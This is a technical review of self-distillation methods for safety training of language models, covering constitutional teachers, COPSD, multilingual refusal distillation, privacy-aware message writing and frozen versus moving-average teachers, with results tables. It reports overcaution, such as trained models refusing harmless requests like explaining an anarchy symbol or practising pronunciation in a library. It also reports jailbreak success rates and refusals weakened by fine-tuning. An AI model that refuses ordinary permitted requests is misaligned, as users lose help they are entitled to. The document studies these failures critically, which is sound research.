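In mathematics, self-distillation can fail because the student learns to reproduce traces of a reference solution that only the teacher sees. Wen and colleagues checked for such copying here by measuring the Jaccard similarity between the teacher's extra text and the student's answers, which is the number of distinct words the two share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. The similarity was at most 0.08, which they take as evidence against copying.

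This measure can miss copying when one text is much longer than the other. If a constitution has 300 different words and an answer has 60, the similarity cannot exceed 0.2, even if every word of the answer appears in the constitution. A similarity of 0.08 would mean about 27 shared words, nearly half of those in the answer. Copying is still an unlikely cause, because the constitution contains no answers to copy.

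### The same collapse with a frozen teacher

The pilot's equations show the teacher's input but not whether its weights change. A later experiment in the paper used the original model, with its weights fixed, as the teacher. The student again became safer and less helpful, with 99.69 on VLSBench and a helpfulness win rate of 21.38. The collapse therefore doesn't require feedback through the teacher's weights.

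The distortion comes from the constitution in the teacher's prompt, which makes the teacher's answers shorter, less varied and more like refusals. The student learns to answer the same way without the constitution. The general prompts did not prevent the damage, even though they carry no constitution and so should have kept the student close to the starting model.

Two further runs suggest that the teacher was the main cause. Removing the constitution from 15% of the safety prompts left helpfulness almost unchanged at 22.24. Keeping those prompts but replacing the original teacher with one that had extra training raised helpfulness to 81.29 and the safety win rate to 77.76.

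### The role of reverse KL

Wen and colleagues argue that reverse KL makes the problem worse by pushing the student away from any output to which the teacher assigns low probability. The car example makes this plausible, since reverse KL was lower for the student with a single refusal.

The variant with added forward KL kept most of its helpfulness, which seems to support them, but it lost the safety gains. Its safety score on SIUO fell to 51.50, well below the starting model's 68.86. Wen and colleagues suggest that forward KL weakened the pressure against unsafe words. That can't be the whole explanation, because a student that matched the safe teacher exactly would minimise both divergences. Forward KL alone also made OPSA's student safer than the equal mixture did.

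In the other runs, too, the teacher's behaviour seems to matter more than the choice of divergence. The variant that uses the teacher only to assign credit doesn't have KL divergence from the teacher as its main objective, yet its helpfulness fell to 21.01, against 50.70 for GRPO. The run with the retrained teacher used a reverse-KL signal and became more helpful.

The pilot also differs from the method it builds on. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with a frozen teacher that saw reference solutions. They chose forward KL after testing both directions on Qwen3-1.7B. After 100 steps, the model's score on the AIME 2025 competition problems had risen from 36.7 to 41.1 with forward KL and fallen to 35.0 with reverse KL. They also capped how much any one vocabulary entry could add to the loss at each position, because stylistic words often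 diverged more than mathematical ones. Without the cap, accuracy deteriorated during training. The pilot's published loss uses reverse KL and has no cap, so the pilot does not directly test their full method.

### Cautious teachers with less cautious students

A cautious teacher doesn't always produce an equally cautious student. PolicyAlign's Qwen2.5-7B was one example, and Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in two other models. The table shows how many of XSTest's harmless requests those two models answered.

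| Model | Start | Start, with the policy in its prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 92.0% | 68.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96.4% | 82.4% | 90.4% |

On the LLaMA model, the policy made the prompted model refuse almost a third of the harmless requests, but the student learned very little of this behavior. Plain self-distillation in *EOPSA* also raised over-refusal only modestly, from 1.20% to 4.02% on Qwen3-4B and from 1.40% to 5.40% on R1-Distill-7B.

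*SafeSteer* (2026) gives a more extreme example. The method steers its teacher towards refusal, and the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the students showed no over-refusal on any of four models. A teacher's behaviour on harmless requests therefore doesn't determine what the student learns.

These tests may have missed the kind of damage seen in the pilot because they measure refusals or compliance. The pilot's student also did well on VLGuard's compliance score, but it showed losses in answer length, variety and direct comparisons with the starting model. Training length may also matter, since Wu and colleagues trained for 50 steps, while the main runs in Wen and colleagues lasted 186.

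### The geometric account

Wen and colleagues also explain the collapse mathematically. They represent an answer as a point with two coordinates, H for expressiveness and S for how strongly the answer violates the constitution. The constitution acts as a boundary that pushes back only when S is above a limit. The two axes need not be at right angles, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Beyond the boundary, expressiveness changes at the rate

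v_H ≈ [ρβη / (1 − ρ²)] × max(0, S − S_limit)

where β is the weight given to the constitution and η is the steepness of the boundary. If ρ is negative, pushing S down also pushes H down. Wen and colleagues call this geometric leakage.

If ρ is −0.5, βη is 1 and an answer is one unit past the limit, the answer's violation falls at a rate of 1.33 and its expressiveness at a rate of 0.67. The model therefore loses half a unit of expressiveness for each unit of safety it gains. If ρ were zero, it would lose no expressiveness.

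In mathematics, by contrast, the model is attracted to the reference solution. If the solution has expressiveness L*, the account gives a rate of −βγ(H − L*), where γ is the strength of the attraction. The model moves directly towards the solution's brevity, whatever the angle between the axes. A later section describes how reasoning models can also lose expressed uncertainty in self-distillation.

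This account is mostly a set of assumptions: that two such axes exist, that ρ is negative, and that the boundary's push is much stronger than the model's ordinary language habits. Wen and colleagues did not estimate ρ from a trained model. They measured the length, variety, entropy and type of the answers, and those measurements fit equally well with the simpler explanation that the student imitates a teacher that gives short answers.

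The formula also doesn't explain over-refusal. A correct answer about the anarchy symbol is already within the limit, so the limit shouldn't change it, but the trained model still opened with a refusal. Training on dangerous requests could change answers to harmless ones through shared weights, but the formula describes only one answer at a time.

The predicted loss also depends on how expressiveness is measured. In the example, the answer moves at right angles to the expressiveness axis, so its projection onto that axis doesn't change (−0.67 + 0.5 × 1.33 = 0). Its coordinate H falls only because the axes aren't perpendicular to each other. The geometry illustrates a trade-off between safety and expressiveness, but it doesn't establish the cause.

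### COPSD retrains the teacher first

The proposed remedy, Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation (COPSD), fine-tunes the teacher before using it. Wen and colleagues train a copy of the model for two epochs on 5,000 examples, with the constitution in the prompt. The model itself writes the answers to general questions, so the teacher learns to keep its usual style when the constitution is present.

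Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 are given the constitution and answer safety questions, and a language model selects the answers that are both safer and more useful. The starting model then rewrites the selected answers in its own style. The final selection roughly matches the starting model's usual answer lengths, which counters the shortening seen in the pilot.

This teacher then stays frozen during distillation. The student writes sixteen answers to each prompt, and each token gets the score

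log P_T(token | request, constitution) − log P_S(token | request)

where P_T and P_S are the probabilities that teacher and student give the token after the same preceding text. If the teacher gives it 0.4 and the student 0.1, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39, which favours the token. Training adds up the scores from each position to the end of the answer and compares the totals across the sixteen answers. A small penalty keeps the student close to a reference model.

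A hybrid version also uses the reward model used for GRPO. The reward determines whether the whole answer gets credit or blame, and the teacher's score adjusts each token's share.

### Results against reward-trained models

The next table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. Safe-RLHF-V is another reinforcement-learning method, with separate scores for safety and helpfulness.

| Training | Safety win rate | Helpfulness win rate | VLGuard safety | VLGuard compliance | MathVista |
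|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.00 | 50.00 | 70.40 | 94.98 | 74.80 |
| Pilot with constitution | 64.52 | 25.00 | 91.70 | 96.59 | 71.10 |
| GRPO | 63.84 | 50.70 | 95.10 | 51.79 | 57.30 |
| Safe-RLHF-V | 65.87 | 25.43 | 88.20 | 77.60 | 59.90 |
| COPSD | 77.76 | 81.29 | 81.10 | 94.80 | 72.70 |
| COPSD, hybrid | 84.21 | 75.27 | 86.30 | 97.13 | 72.50 |

COPSD does much better than GRPO in direct comparisons and keeps more of the model's reasoning ability. But GRPO scores higher on all four absolute safety tests, including SIUO (85.03 against 78.44 for standard COPSD). COPSD also scores about ten points lower than the pilot on VLGuard safety. Part of COPSD's helpfulness therefore comes with weaker safety on some tests.

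An outside reward did not prevent collapse either. GRPO's entropy fell throughout training, and its compliance score on VLGuard dropped by almost half. But this failure depended on the model. On InternVL-3.5-8B, GRPO's compliance score stayed at 97.13, and its helpfulness win rate (82.79) was about the same as COPSD's (82.53).

Longer answers did not always mean better judgment. When asked about the anarchy sticker, the COPSD model didn't recognise the symbol, said it couldn't rule out a drug, and gave the number for poison control. Wen and colleagues present this as a success, but the starting model had answered correctly. In another example, a user asked for help practising English pronunciation and supplied a picture of a library. The COPSD model first refused to help with practice in a public library, then suggested practising elsewhere.

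### Changes to the teacher's training

Training the teacher for five epochs instead of two cut the student's safety win rate from 77.76 to 55.69. The five-epoch teacher still wrote fairly long answers with high entropy, but its student's answers lost much of their variety. A trainer therefore can't judge a teacher by the length and entropy of its answers alone, because a student can collapse even when its teacher's answers aren't short.

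Removing the self-written answers from the teacher's training data left the student about as safe but lowered its MathVista score from 72.70 to 64.60. Its results on most other general tests also got worse, so the self-written answers seem to protect general ability more than safety.

When Wen and colleagues used the original model as the teacher for prompts without a constitution and the retrained model for the rest, the student's safety win rate fell to 49.75 and its helpfulness to 46.90, close to the starting model's. Some of the prompts without a constitution were safety prompts, so the original model could teach the student to return to its old unsafe answers.

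The COPSD student also outperformed its own teacher when Wen and colleagues tested both without the constitution. But the teacher had the constitution in its prompt throughout training, so this doesn't show that the student surpassed the teacher as it was used in distillation.

### How much comes from outside answers

Two baselines help separate the effect of the outside answers from the rest of the method. The first fine-tunes the model on COPSD's mixed data without the constitution. The second uses that fine-tuned model as the teacher for on-policy distillation, also without a constitution. Each cell gives the BeaverTails-V win rates for safety and helpfulness.

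| Model | Fine-tuning on the mixed data | Distillation without a constitution | COPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 59.59, 56.45 | 62.14, 62.65 | 77.76, 81.29 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 74.53, 83.94 | 76.23, 82.15 | 90.49, 93.32 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 77.67, 78.90 | 79.29, 83.99 | 84.21, 82.53 |

Fine-tuning on the data alone achieved only 35% of COPSD's safety gain over the starting model and 21% of its helpfulness gain on Qwen3-VL-4B. Keeping the constitution in the teacher's prompt made a large difference for that model. The data alone achieved 61% of the safety gain and 78% of the helpfulness gain on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 81% and 89% on InternVL. For those two models, ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset that included the stronger models' answers produced most of the improvement.

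The choice of judges may inflate these gains. Qwen3-VL-235B and GPT-5.4 judged the final answers and had also written some of the training answers, so they may favor a student trained on those answers. Having the starting model rewrite them reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the rewritten answers can keep the original content and structure. The same judges scored the baselines, which learned from the same data, so this bias is less likely to explain COPSD's lead over them.

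Wen and colleagues tried removing the self-written answers from the teacher's training, but not the outside answers. Training a teacher only on the model's own filtered answers, as in ThinkSafe, would show whether the model can correct its shortened target without help from stronger models.

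## Frozen and moving teachers in multilingual safety and privacy training

The damage from the constitution came through the teacher's context. Two other safety studies from 2026 tested feedback through the teacher's weights by varying how the teacher updates while keeping its context the same. A frozen teacher worked best for training a model to refuse harmful requests in many languages, but a moving-average teacher worked better for training a model to keep private details out of messages where they don't belong.

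### Using English refusals to teach other languages

Language models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer the same request in a language with less training text. On MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages, LLaMA-3-8B gave unsafe or meaningless answers to 2.5% of the English requests and 39.4% of the Javanese ones. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's behaviour in English to correct its behaviour in other languages.

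In Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), the student might receive a request in Bengali. The teacher receives the same request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the reverse KL divergence from the teacher at each position. Training requires translated requests but no example refusals in any language.

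Each position in the answer is weighted by the teacher's confidence multiplied by the student's disagreement. Confidence is one minus the normalised entropy of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and disagreement is one minus the student's probability for the teacher's top choice. If the teacher's confidence is 0.9 and the student gives the teacher's top choice a probability of 20%, the weight is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the student already gives it 95%, the weight is only 0.045. The weights are then rescaled to average one over the answer. A moving teacher would therefore change how much each position counts as well as the target at that position.

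The training requests come in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, and the tests add six languages that the training leaves out.

### What happened when the multilingual teacher moved

Qin and colleagues compared a frozen teacher with EMA teachers at three update rates, all on Qwen3-8B. The failure rates count unsafe and meaningless answers and are averaged over ten languages. PKU-SafeRLHF is another set of harmful requests. The last two columns give accuracy on multilingual tests of general knowledge (MMMLU) and school mathematics (MGSM).

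| Teacher | MultiJail failures | PKU-SafeRLHF failures | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.68% | 22.08% | 64.65% | 64.87% |
| Frozen | 10.04% | 7.62% | 66.76% | 74.04% |
| EMA, rate 0.01 | 12.03% | 6.70% | 65.59% | 69.35% |
| EMA, rate 0.02 | 14.67% | 6.74% | 64.62% | 69.16% |
| EMA, rate 0.05 | 35.49% | 22.24% | 58.46% | 69.24% |

The frozen teacher gave the best balance. With a moving teacher at a rate of 0.01, the student was slightly safer on one test and slightly less safe on the other, and it scored 1.2 points lower on general knowledge and 4.7 points lower on mathematics than with the frozen teacher. In *EOPSA*, refreshing the teacher similarly improved safety but reduced reasoning ability.

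With an EMA update rate of 0.05, the student failed more often on MultiJail than the untrained model and no less often on PKU-SafeRLHF. Qin and colleagues describe a severe collapse in both safety and general ability, but only general knowledge scores show the loss of ability. Mathematics scores stayed at the level of the slower EMA runs and above the starting score.

That starting score is a poor baseline, though. Before training, the model solved 84.4% of the mathematics problems in Spanish but only 51.6% in English, which suggests a problem with how it answered in English rather than with its arithmetic. English and Chinese account for about half of the frozen run's gain in mathematics, so comparisons between teachers are more reliable than comparisons with the untrained model.

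The failure rates also count both meaningless and unsafe answers. With the frozen teacher, the student still failed on 67.62% of Swahili requests, giving meaningless answers to 60.95% and unsafe answers to only 6.67%. Meaningless Swahili answers therefore make up about 6 of the 10.04 points in the table, and an increase in them could explain the small rise at a rate of 0.01. It could not explain the result at 0.05, because even if every Swahili answer failed, the other nine languages would have to average at least 28% failures, compared with under 4% for the frozen run. Some of those failures may still be meaningless rather than unsafe. None of the four tests measures over-refusal.

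Qin and colleagues suggest that copying the student into the teacher corrupts the English safety skill that the method relies on. This is plausible, since the loss doesn't measure how the model behaves when given the teacher's prompt. But they measured the teacher's failure rate only for the frozen copy. Measuring it for the EMA teacher during training would show whether the skill disappeared.

Freezing the weights did not make every context safe. On LLaMA-3-8B, Qin and colleagues also changed the extra text that the frozen teacher received:

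| Teacher's extra text | MultiJail failures | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.21% | 48.17% | 56.04% |
| A reference refusal | 11.55% | 18.58% | 30.65% |
| English request only | 6.98% | 30.31% | 16.00% |
| Reasoning instruction only | 8.00% | 34.56% | 38.62% |
| English request and reasoning instruction | 2.03% | 48.16% | 58.11% |

Giving the teacher a finished refusal in its context lowered the student's general knowledge score by almost 30 points. Qin and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning and leaked information. The same context changes hardly affected Qwen3-8B's ability, so the harm from a given context depends on the model.

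### Deciding what to share

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, privacy depends on whether information reaches the right people for the right purpose. A hotel needs a guest's name and dates but not her prescription. *It Takes Two* (2026) trains models to make this distinction when they write messages for a user whose details they can see. Its training data is 590 invented tasks, with labels for which details are appropriate to share and which aren't. The model itself writes a short explanation of each label.

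The method, SelfCI, gives these explanations to two teachers with the same weights. The utility teacher reads why some details belong in the message, and the privacy teacher reads why others don't. The student sees neither set of explanations and minimises the average of its reverse KL divergences from the two. If the teachers are fixed, this is equivalent to matching a single target proportional to

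√(P_utility × P_privacy)

Suppose the message to the hotel can continue with the guest's room preference, continue with her prescription, or end. The utility teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the privacy teacher gives them 0.45, 0.01 and 0.54. The combined target is about 0.64, 0.07 and 0.29. The prescription's probability is low because the privacy teacher gives it only 0.01, while the room preference ends up with a higher probability than either teacher gave it.

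*It Takes Two* tests the model on 73 further tasks, with five answers to each. Integrity is the share of answers that contain no inappropriate detail, utility is the share that contain every necessary detail, and the last column gives the share that meet both conditions. All the students are Qwen3-4B-Instruct. "Interpolation" means mixing the student's and teacher's raw scores for each token to form the target.

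| Teacher | Integrity | Utility | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.08% | 65.75% | 36.16% |
| Fixed | 73.97% | 65.21% | 47.12% |
| Interpolation | 74.25% | 66.03% | 47.12% |
| EMA, rate 0.0001 | 77.81% | 66.03% | 48.77% |
| EMA, rate 0.001 | 85.21% | 64.11% | 55.34% |
| EMA, rate 0.01 | 89.04% | 68.77% | 58.63% |
| EMA, rate 0.001, with interpolation | 89.04% | 62.74% | 54.79% |

The combined score rises with the update rate up to 0.01, but performance degraded significantly within a few epochs when the teacher used the student's current weights. *It Takes Two* attributes this degradation to a target that moves with the student and can reinforce its temporary errors, but reports no scores for the run.

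It also reports, again without a measurement, that training was less stable at 0.01 than at 0.001, so it uses 0.001 in its main experiments. The table can't show the instability because each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of 66 tasks, so a run that peaked and then deteriorated could still score well. The 0.01 run's lead is also small, at 12 more successful answers out of 365. The 0.001 run beat the fixed teacher by 30 answers, which is better evidence that some movement of the teacher helped.

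According to *It Takes Two*, the fixed teacher grows stale as the student changes. The interpolation result fits the idea that the target itself limited the student. If the target is a mixture of the student's scores and a fixed teacher's, the student matches it only once it matches the teacher, so interpolation makes each correction smaller but doesn't change where the student ends up. If the teacher in that run was fixed, this would explain why that run's combined score is the same as the fixed teacher's.

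### Half-lives and the length of training

An update rate of 0.01 reduced ability in one study and gave the highest scores in the other. The half-life in steps is the same, but the steps are not comparable because Qin and colleagues trained on batches of 16 or 32 requests, while *It Takes Two* trained on two at a time.

| Study | Update rate | Half-life in steps | Half-life in training requests |
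|---|---|---|---|
| MSD | 0.01 | 69 | 1,100–2,200 |
| MSD | 0.02 | 34 | 550–1,100 |
| MSD | 0.05 | 14 | 220–430 |
| SelfCI | 0.0001 | 6,931 | 13,900 |
| SelfCI | 0.001 | 693 | 1,400 |
| SelfCI | 0.01 | 69 | 140 |

Per request, SelfCI's usual teacher moves about as fast as MSD's slowest EMA teacher, and SelfCI's fastest EMA teacher moves faster than the one that ruined MSD's student. EMA speed therefore can't by itself explain the disagreement between SelfCI and MSD.

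How far the student moves from its starting point may matter more. If it stays close, a teacher can follow it closely without much risk. Qin and colleagues trained all the model's weights, while *It Takes Two* trained only small LoRA adapters in two parts of the attention layers, at a learning rate of 0.000001. Neither study reports this distance.

The runs also differ in length. SelfCI trains for 30 epochs of 295 steps, or 8,850 steps. By the end, the starting weights make up 41% of the teacher at a rate of 0.0001 and close to none of it at 0.001. One epoch of MSD takes 350 to 700 steps, but the paper doesn't state how many epochs its main runs lasted. At a rate of 0.01, the starting weights would make up 3% of the teacher or less after one epoch.

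Most of MSD's improvement came early, so its frozen teacher had little time to become outdated. In a separate test limited to 30 minutes on one graphics card, about a sixth of an epoch, the student's MultiJail failure rate fell from 21.68% to 10.96%. The full run reached 10.04%. SelfCI improved more slowly. Its combined score passed 40% within three epochs, when the starting weights still made up about 41% of the teacher, and most of the gain beyond 40% came after that.

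### Whether the teacher already has the skill

Another difference that could account for both results is that MSD's teacher could already do what the student had to learn. Before any training, giving Qwen3-8B the English request and reasoning instruction cut its failure rate from 21.68% to 5.68% on MultiJail and from 22.08% to 5.12% on PKU-SafeRLHF. The trained student still failed more often than this teacher on both tests. Updating the teacher therefore offered little benefit and risked damaging a skill it already had.

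SelfCI's teachers had more room to improve, and a frozen copy would have missed the gains they made during training. Their scores on the training tasks rose over the epochs, and after several epochs their combined target did better than either teacher alone. The targets also moved closer to the predictions of a model that sees only the appropriate details, which is the method's ideal.

A teacher can improve in this way because its context adds to whatever the student has learned. Once the student leaves out a prescription more often with no explanation in its context, a copy with the same weights that is given the explanation may leave it out even more reliably. In the earlier log-odds example, the same feedback led to over-refusal.

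The hypothesis is therefore that freezing the teacher works best when the context brings out nearly all of the desired skill at the start, and that slow updates help when the teacher still has to learn part of it. Qin and colleagues nearly state the first half of this hypothesis when they warn that their method depends on strong existing safeguards in the source language. If those safeguards are weak, they expect the student to inherit or even amplify the teacher's failures.

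Results with larger teachers give the hypothesis some support. When *It Takes Two* replaced its fixed self-teacher with a fixed Qwen3-32B that received the same kind of feedback, the student's combined score rose from 47.12% to 51.23%. The better fixed teacher closed half of the gap to the EMA run. *It Takes Two* attributes the remaining gap to the mismatch between two different models. In MSD, a frozen Qwen3-32B did worse than the frozen self-teacher, with 12.07% failures on MultiJail, but the baseline's description doesn't say whether it received the English request.

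Other evidence is less favourable. The LLaMA-3-8B student failed on 2.03% of MultiJail requests and its frozen teacher on 3.75%, so a student can outperform a frozen teacher. SelfCI's two opposing teachers, one discouraging sharing and the other encouraging it, might also have made updates safer. That is unlikely to be the whole reason, because a version with all the explanations in a single teacher's prompt reached 51.51% without collapsing.

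A proper test would vary the teacher's starting skill while holding the model, the task and the trainable weights constant. The privacy task suits this well because the trainer could give the teacher a bare list of labels, the self-written explanations, or a complete correct message, and score each version before training. Each version would then train one student with a frozen teacher and two with moving teachers, updated at rates of 0.001 and 0.01. If the hypothesis is right, the advantage of the moving teachers should shrink as the starting score rises, and eventually reverse. *It Takes Two* ran part of this experiment and found a combined score of 51.51% with bare labels and 55.34% with explanations, but it used only an EMA teacher.

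One more run would show whether an EMA teacher helps only because it becomes a better teacher or also because it keeps pace with its student. The trainer could take the EMA teacher from the end of a successful run, freeze it, and use it to train a new student from the original weights. If the new student did as well as the first, the benefit would come from what the teacher had learned. If it did worse, the teacher's gradual movement would matter too. COPSD's frozen teacher is similar, but it had learned partly from stronger models.

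Results from these runs should include the final checkpoint as well as the best one, and the teacher's score throughout training. Repeating the comparison with full fine-tuning would show whether SelfCI tolerates moving teachers because its adapters are small.

### Averaging the weights that users receive

A moving average of a model's weights can also protect safety when it isn't used as a teacher. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025; not the group behind SDD) studied ordinary fine-tuning on harmless instructions and answers, which can weaken a model's existing refusals. They kept a moving average of the weights during training and evaluated that average as the finished model.

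The table shows results for Llama-2-Chat-7B. A harmful request counts as successful if the answer contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. MT-Bench measures ordinary helpfulness on a scale that goes up to 10. "Tuned settings" means ordinary fine-tuning with better-chosen learning rate, batch size and similar settings.

| Training data | Method | Harmful requests that succeed | MT-Bench |
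|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96% | 4.46 |
| Dolly | Tuned settings | 4.62% | 4.89 |
| Dolly | Weight averaging | 2.70% | 4.33 |
| Alpaca | Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.46% | 4.98 |
| Alpaca | Tuned settings | 8.08% | 4.67 |
| Alpaca | Weight averaging | 3.08% | 5.38 |

Better settings alone removed most of the damage from training on Dolly, and weight averaging reduced it further. Weight averaging also worked on two other models trained on Dolly, lowering the success rate of plainly harmful requests from 63.46% to 3.08% on Qwen2.5-3B and from 49.04% to 1.54% on Phi-3. It protected much less against jailbreaks. On Qwen2.5-3B, 70.55% of the WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded, down from 83.10%.

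The published averaging rule doesn't easily explain these gains. It multiplies the old average by η and adds 1 − η times the current weights. The best result in the paper's ablation uses η = 0.25. At that setting, the original weights' share would drop below one in a million within ten steps, so the average would be almost identical to the fine-tuned model. The code may pull the weights back towards the original more strongly than the formula does.

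A simpler experiment gives clearer support for staying near the starting weights. When Kim and colleagues blended the trained model equally with the original, the success rate of harmful requests fell below 3% and helpfulness stayed fairly steady. They also found that models whose weights had moved further tended to comply with more harmful requests. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals broke down before general helpfulness did.

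These results do not show that an EMA copy makes a good teacher. The training answers came from a fixed dataset, and the EMA copy supplied neither targets nor samples, so its errors could not return to the student through the target. Because the EMA copy lies between the starting weights and the current ones, releasing it instead of the fine-tuned student brings the finished model closer to its original, safer state. Using it to replace a frozen teacher, however, moves the teacher further from that state. MSD's teacher lost its advantage when it moved away from its original state.

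Averaging the released weights also works against training meant to remove a behaviour. Kim and colleagues started from a model that already refused and wanted to keep those refusals, but in SDD the starting weights produced the unwanted behaviour, so averaging slowed its removal. Blending MSD's student with its starting model could likewise bring back some of the unsafe answers in Javanese or Bengali.

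## Teacher update schedules tested on reasoning and continual learning

Several research groups compared teacher schedules in 2026 on mathematics, science and tool use. These experiments train abilities, so they provide evidence about the feedback between student and teacher but only indirect evidence about safety. In most of them, the privileged context contains a correct answer to each problem, which adds new outside information to every target, whereas a safety instruction is the same for every request. A teacher that is updated during training could therefore do well in these experiments and still drift in safety training. The two studies in the previous section reached different conclusions about whether to update the teacher in safety training.

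### Moving teachers that beat a frozen one

Shenfeld and colleagues compared three teachers for learning skills from demonstrations. Training diverged with a live teacher. It was stable with a frozen teacher, but the student consistently did worse than with an EMA teacher. They attribute the frozen teacher's weaker results to the fact that it doesn't incorporate the student's progress.

This result fits poorly with the hypothesis that freezing works best when the context already brings out the whole skill. On the tool-use task, the starting model solved 42% of the examples by itself and all of them with a demonstration in its prompt, so the teacher seemed to have nothing left to learn. But the teacher also has to correct the student's own attempts, and the earlier rescue-rate tests on refusals showed that a teacher can do this poorly when an answer starts badly.

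Yin and colleagues measured this in competition mathematics. Their student was Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which skips the long chain of thought the model can produce. The teacher's prompt included the opening of a correct solution. On a fixed set of wrong answers, they measured the probability that a model would stop at the end. They also measured the probability of a word such as "Wait" at the points where corrections had begun in stored answers.

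| | Stops after a wrong answer | Begins to correct itself |
|---|---|---|
| Student, before training | 92.6% | 30.1% |
| Teacher, before training | 90.4% | 32.8% |
| Student, after 200 steps with a live teacher | 26.3% | 77.0% |
| Live teacher, after 200 steps | 41.3% | 77.4% |

The starting teacher nearly always favoured stopping, even with a correct solution in its prompt, and a frozen copy would have kept doing so throughout training. The solution shifted the teacher only slightly towards more checking. The live loop appears to have compounded that shift, much as repeated safety instructions compounded caution in the earlier log-odds example.

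Students trained with a moving teacher all scored higher than the one trained with a frozen teacher. The starting model averaged 19.51% over four competitions, and the frozen teacher's student peaked at 41.04%. Refreshing the teacher every 30, 20 or 10 steps gave peaks of 60.00%, 63.26% and 63.47%. EMA teachers with update rates from 0.3 to 0.7 gave 64.51% to 65.35%, and the live teacher gave 65.97%. Each schedule had only one run, so the differences between the moving teachers mean little, but their lead of 19 to 25 points over the frozen teacher is large.

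Some of this gain probably came from an ability the model already had. Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 62.08% in thinking mode, with answers of about 18,100 tokens. After training with the live teacher, it scored slightly higher in non-thinking mode, with answers of almost the same length. The training loop compounded the model's habit of checking, which helped because more checking raised accuracy on these problems, but the same loop could also compound a less useful habit.

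Smaller models lost accuracy when training with a live teacher went on too long. Qwen3-1.7B peaked at 23.33% at step 30 and fell to 1.53% at step 100, when its answers averaged about 30,000 tokens. It recovered to 21.94% at step 150 and then declined again. Yin and colleagues' full method adds a loss on shorter rewrites of the model's own answers, keeping only rewrites that an answer checker confirms. With this method, the model was still at 25.90% at step 100 but fell to 1.53% at step 200. Qwen3-4B fell from a peak of 60.00% to 49.58% with the live teacher alone, but ended at 61.88% with the full method. The outside check on answers therefore delayed or prevented the decline, but the best-checkpoint scores don't reflect how much the runs differed by the end.

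### A confident teacher that becomes more confident

Training with feedback can also remove self-checking from a model's answers. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* studied this with SDPO, which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues introduced in 2026. In SDPO, the student attempts each problem several times. The teacher receives a successful attempt, or feedback on a failed one, and scores the student's other attempts token by token. SDPO normally uses an EMA teacher with an update rate of 0.05. It shortened answers in both chemistry and mathematics, but accuracy rose in chemistry and fell in mathematics.

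The researchers traced the loss to missing expressions of doubt. They had R1-Distill-7B answer 100 mathematics problems with and without a full solution in the prompt. Without the solution, its answers averaged 13,054 tokens and included an average of 182.5 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With it, the averages fell to 1,873 tokens and 8.8 such words. The guided answers were nearly always correct because the model could follow the solution, but a student without the solution has to find and fix its own mistakes.

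Fine-tuning on 800 such confident answers, all of them correct, cut accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 54.79% to 20.21%, while fine-tuning on 800 correct answers written without help cut it only to 51.04%. On-policy training with a frozen teacher also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024. The drop was about 40% when the teacher saw full solutions, and smaller when the reasoning part of each solution was removed.

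An EMA teacher with an update rate of 0.05 did more harm than a frozen one, which the researchers attribute to growing confidence. The EMA teacher also shortened the answers more. The comparison separates the two sources of damage fairly well, because the context caused a loss even when the teacher was frozen, and updating the teacher's weights added to it.

To test whether the missing doubt caused the drop in accuracy, they trained a model by reinforcement learning and penalised it for using ten words that express doubt. Answers again became shorter and less accurate, though the drop was smaller than with SDPO. This result supports a causal role for expressed doubt, although the penalty could also have disturbed training in other ways.

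This study and Yin and colleagues' both put solutions in the teacher's context, but feedback suppressed checking in this study and strengthened it in theirs. The amount of help may explain the difference. Yin and colleagues gave their teacher at most 512 tokens of a solution and told it to solve the problem in its own way. When R1-Distill-7B received a solution without its reasoning, which left about 640 tokens, its answers stayed long (12,036 tokens) and contained 159.8 words of doubt. Feedback through the weights seems to amplify whatever effect the context has, so the same update schedule can help with one prompt and harm with another.

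SDPO's results also depended on the variety of the training problems. With 128 or fewer training questions, it quickly reached high training scores with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512 questions, the shortening began to lower even the training score. Performance on unseen competition problems was worst with the smallest training set. Similarly, a model trained on a narrow safety dataset might pass every refusal test while becoming overconfident on other questions.

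### Periodic refresh against a fast moving average

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tried to separate the effects of how recent a teacher is and how steady it is. They also used SDPO and tested EMA update rates from 0 (a frozen teacher) to 0.05. On mathematics, a rate of 0.01 gave the best overall results and 0.05 the worst. On tool use, the frozen teacher was best.

They then replaced continuous updating with a refresh every ten steps. One version copied the student fully into the teacher. The other moved the teacher 40% of the way to the student, because ten EMA steps at 0.05 also replace about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of the old teacher. The student weights averaged into this second teacher have a mean age of 19.5 steps, almost the same as the EMA teacher's 19. The five-test average covers mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge.

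| Teacher, mathematics training | Mean age in steps | AIME | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 32.71% | 67.43% |
| Frozen | Grows throughout | 56.42% | 71.88% |
| Full copy every 10 steps | 4.5 | 57.50% | 72.94% |
| 40% copy every 10 steps | 19.5 | 55.00% | 71.84% |
| EMA, rate 0.05 | 19 | 34.38% | 65.34% |

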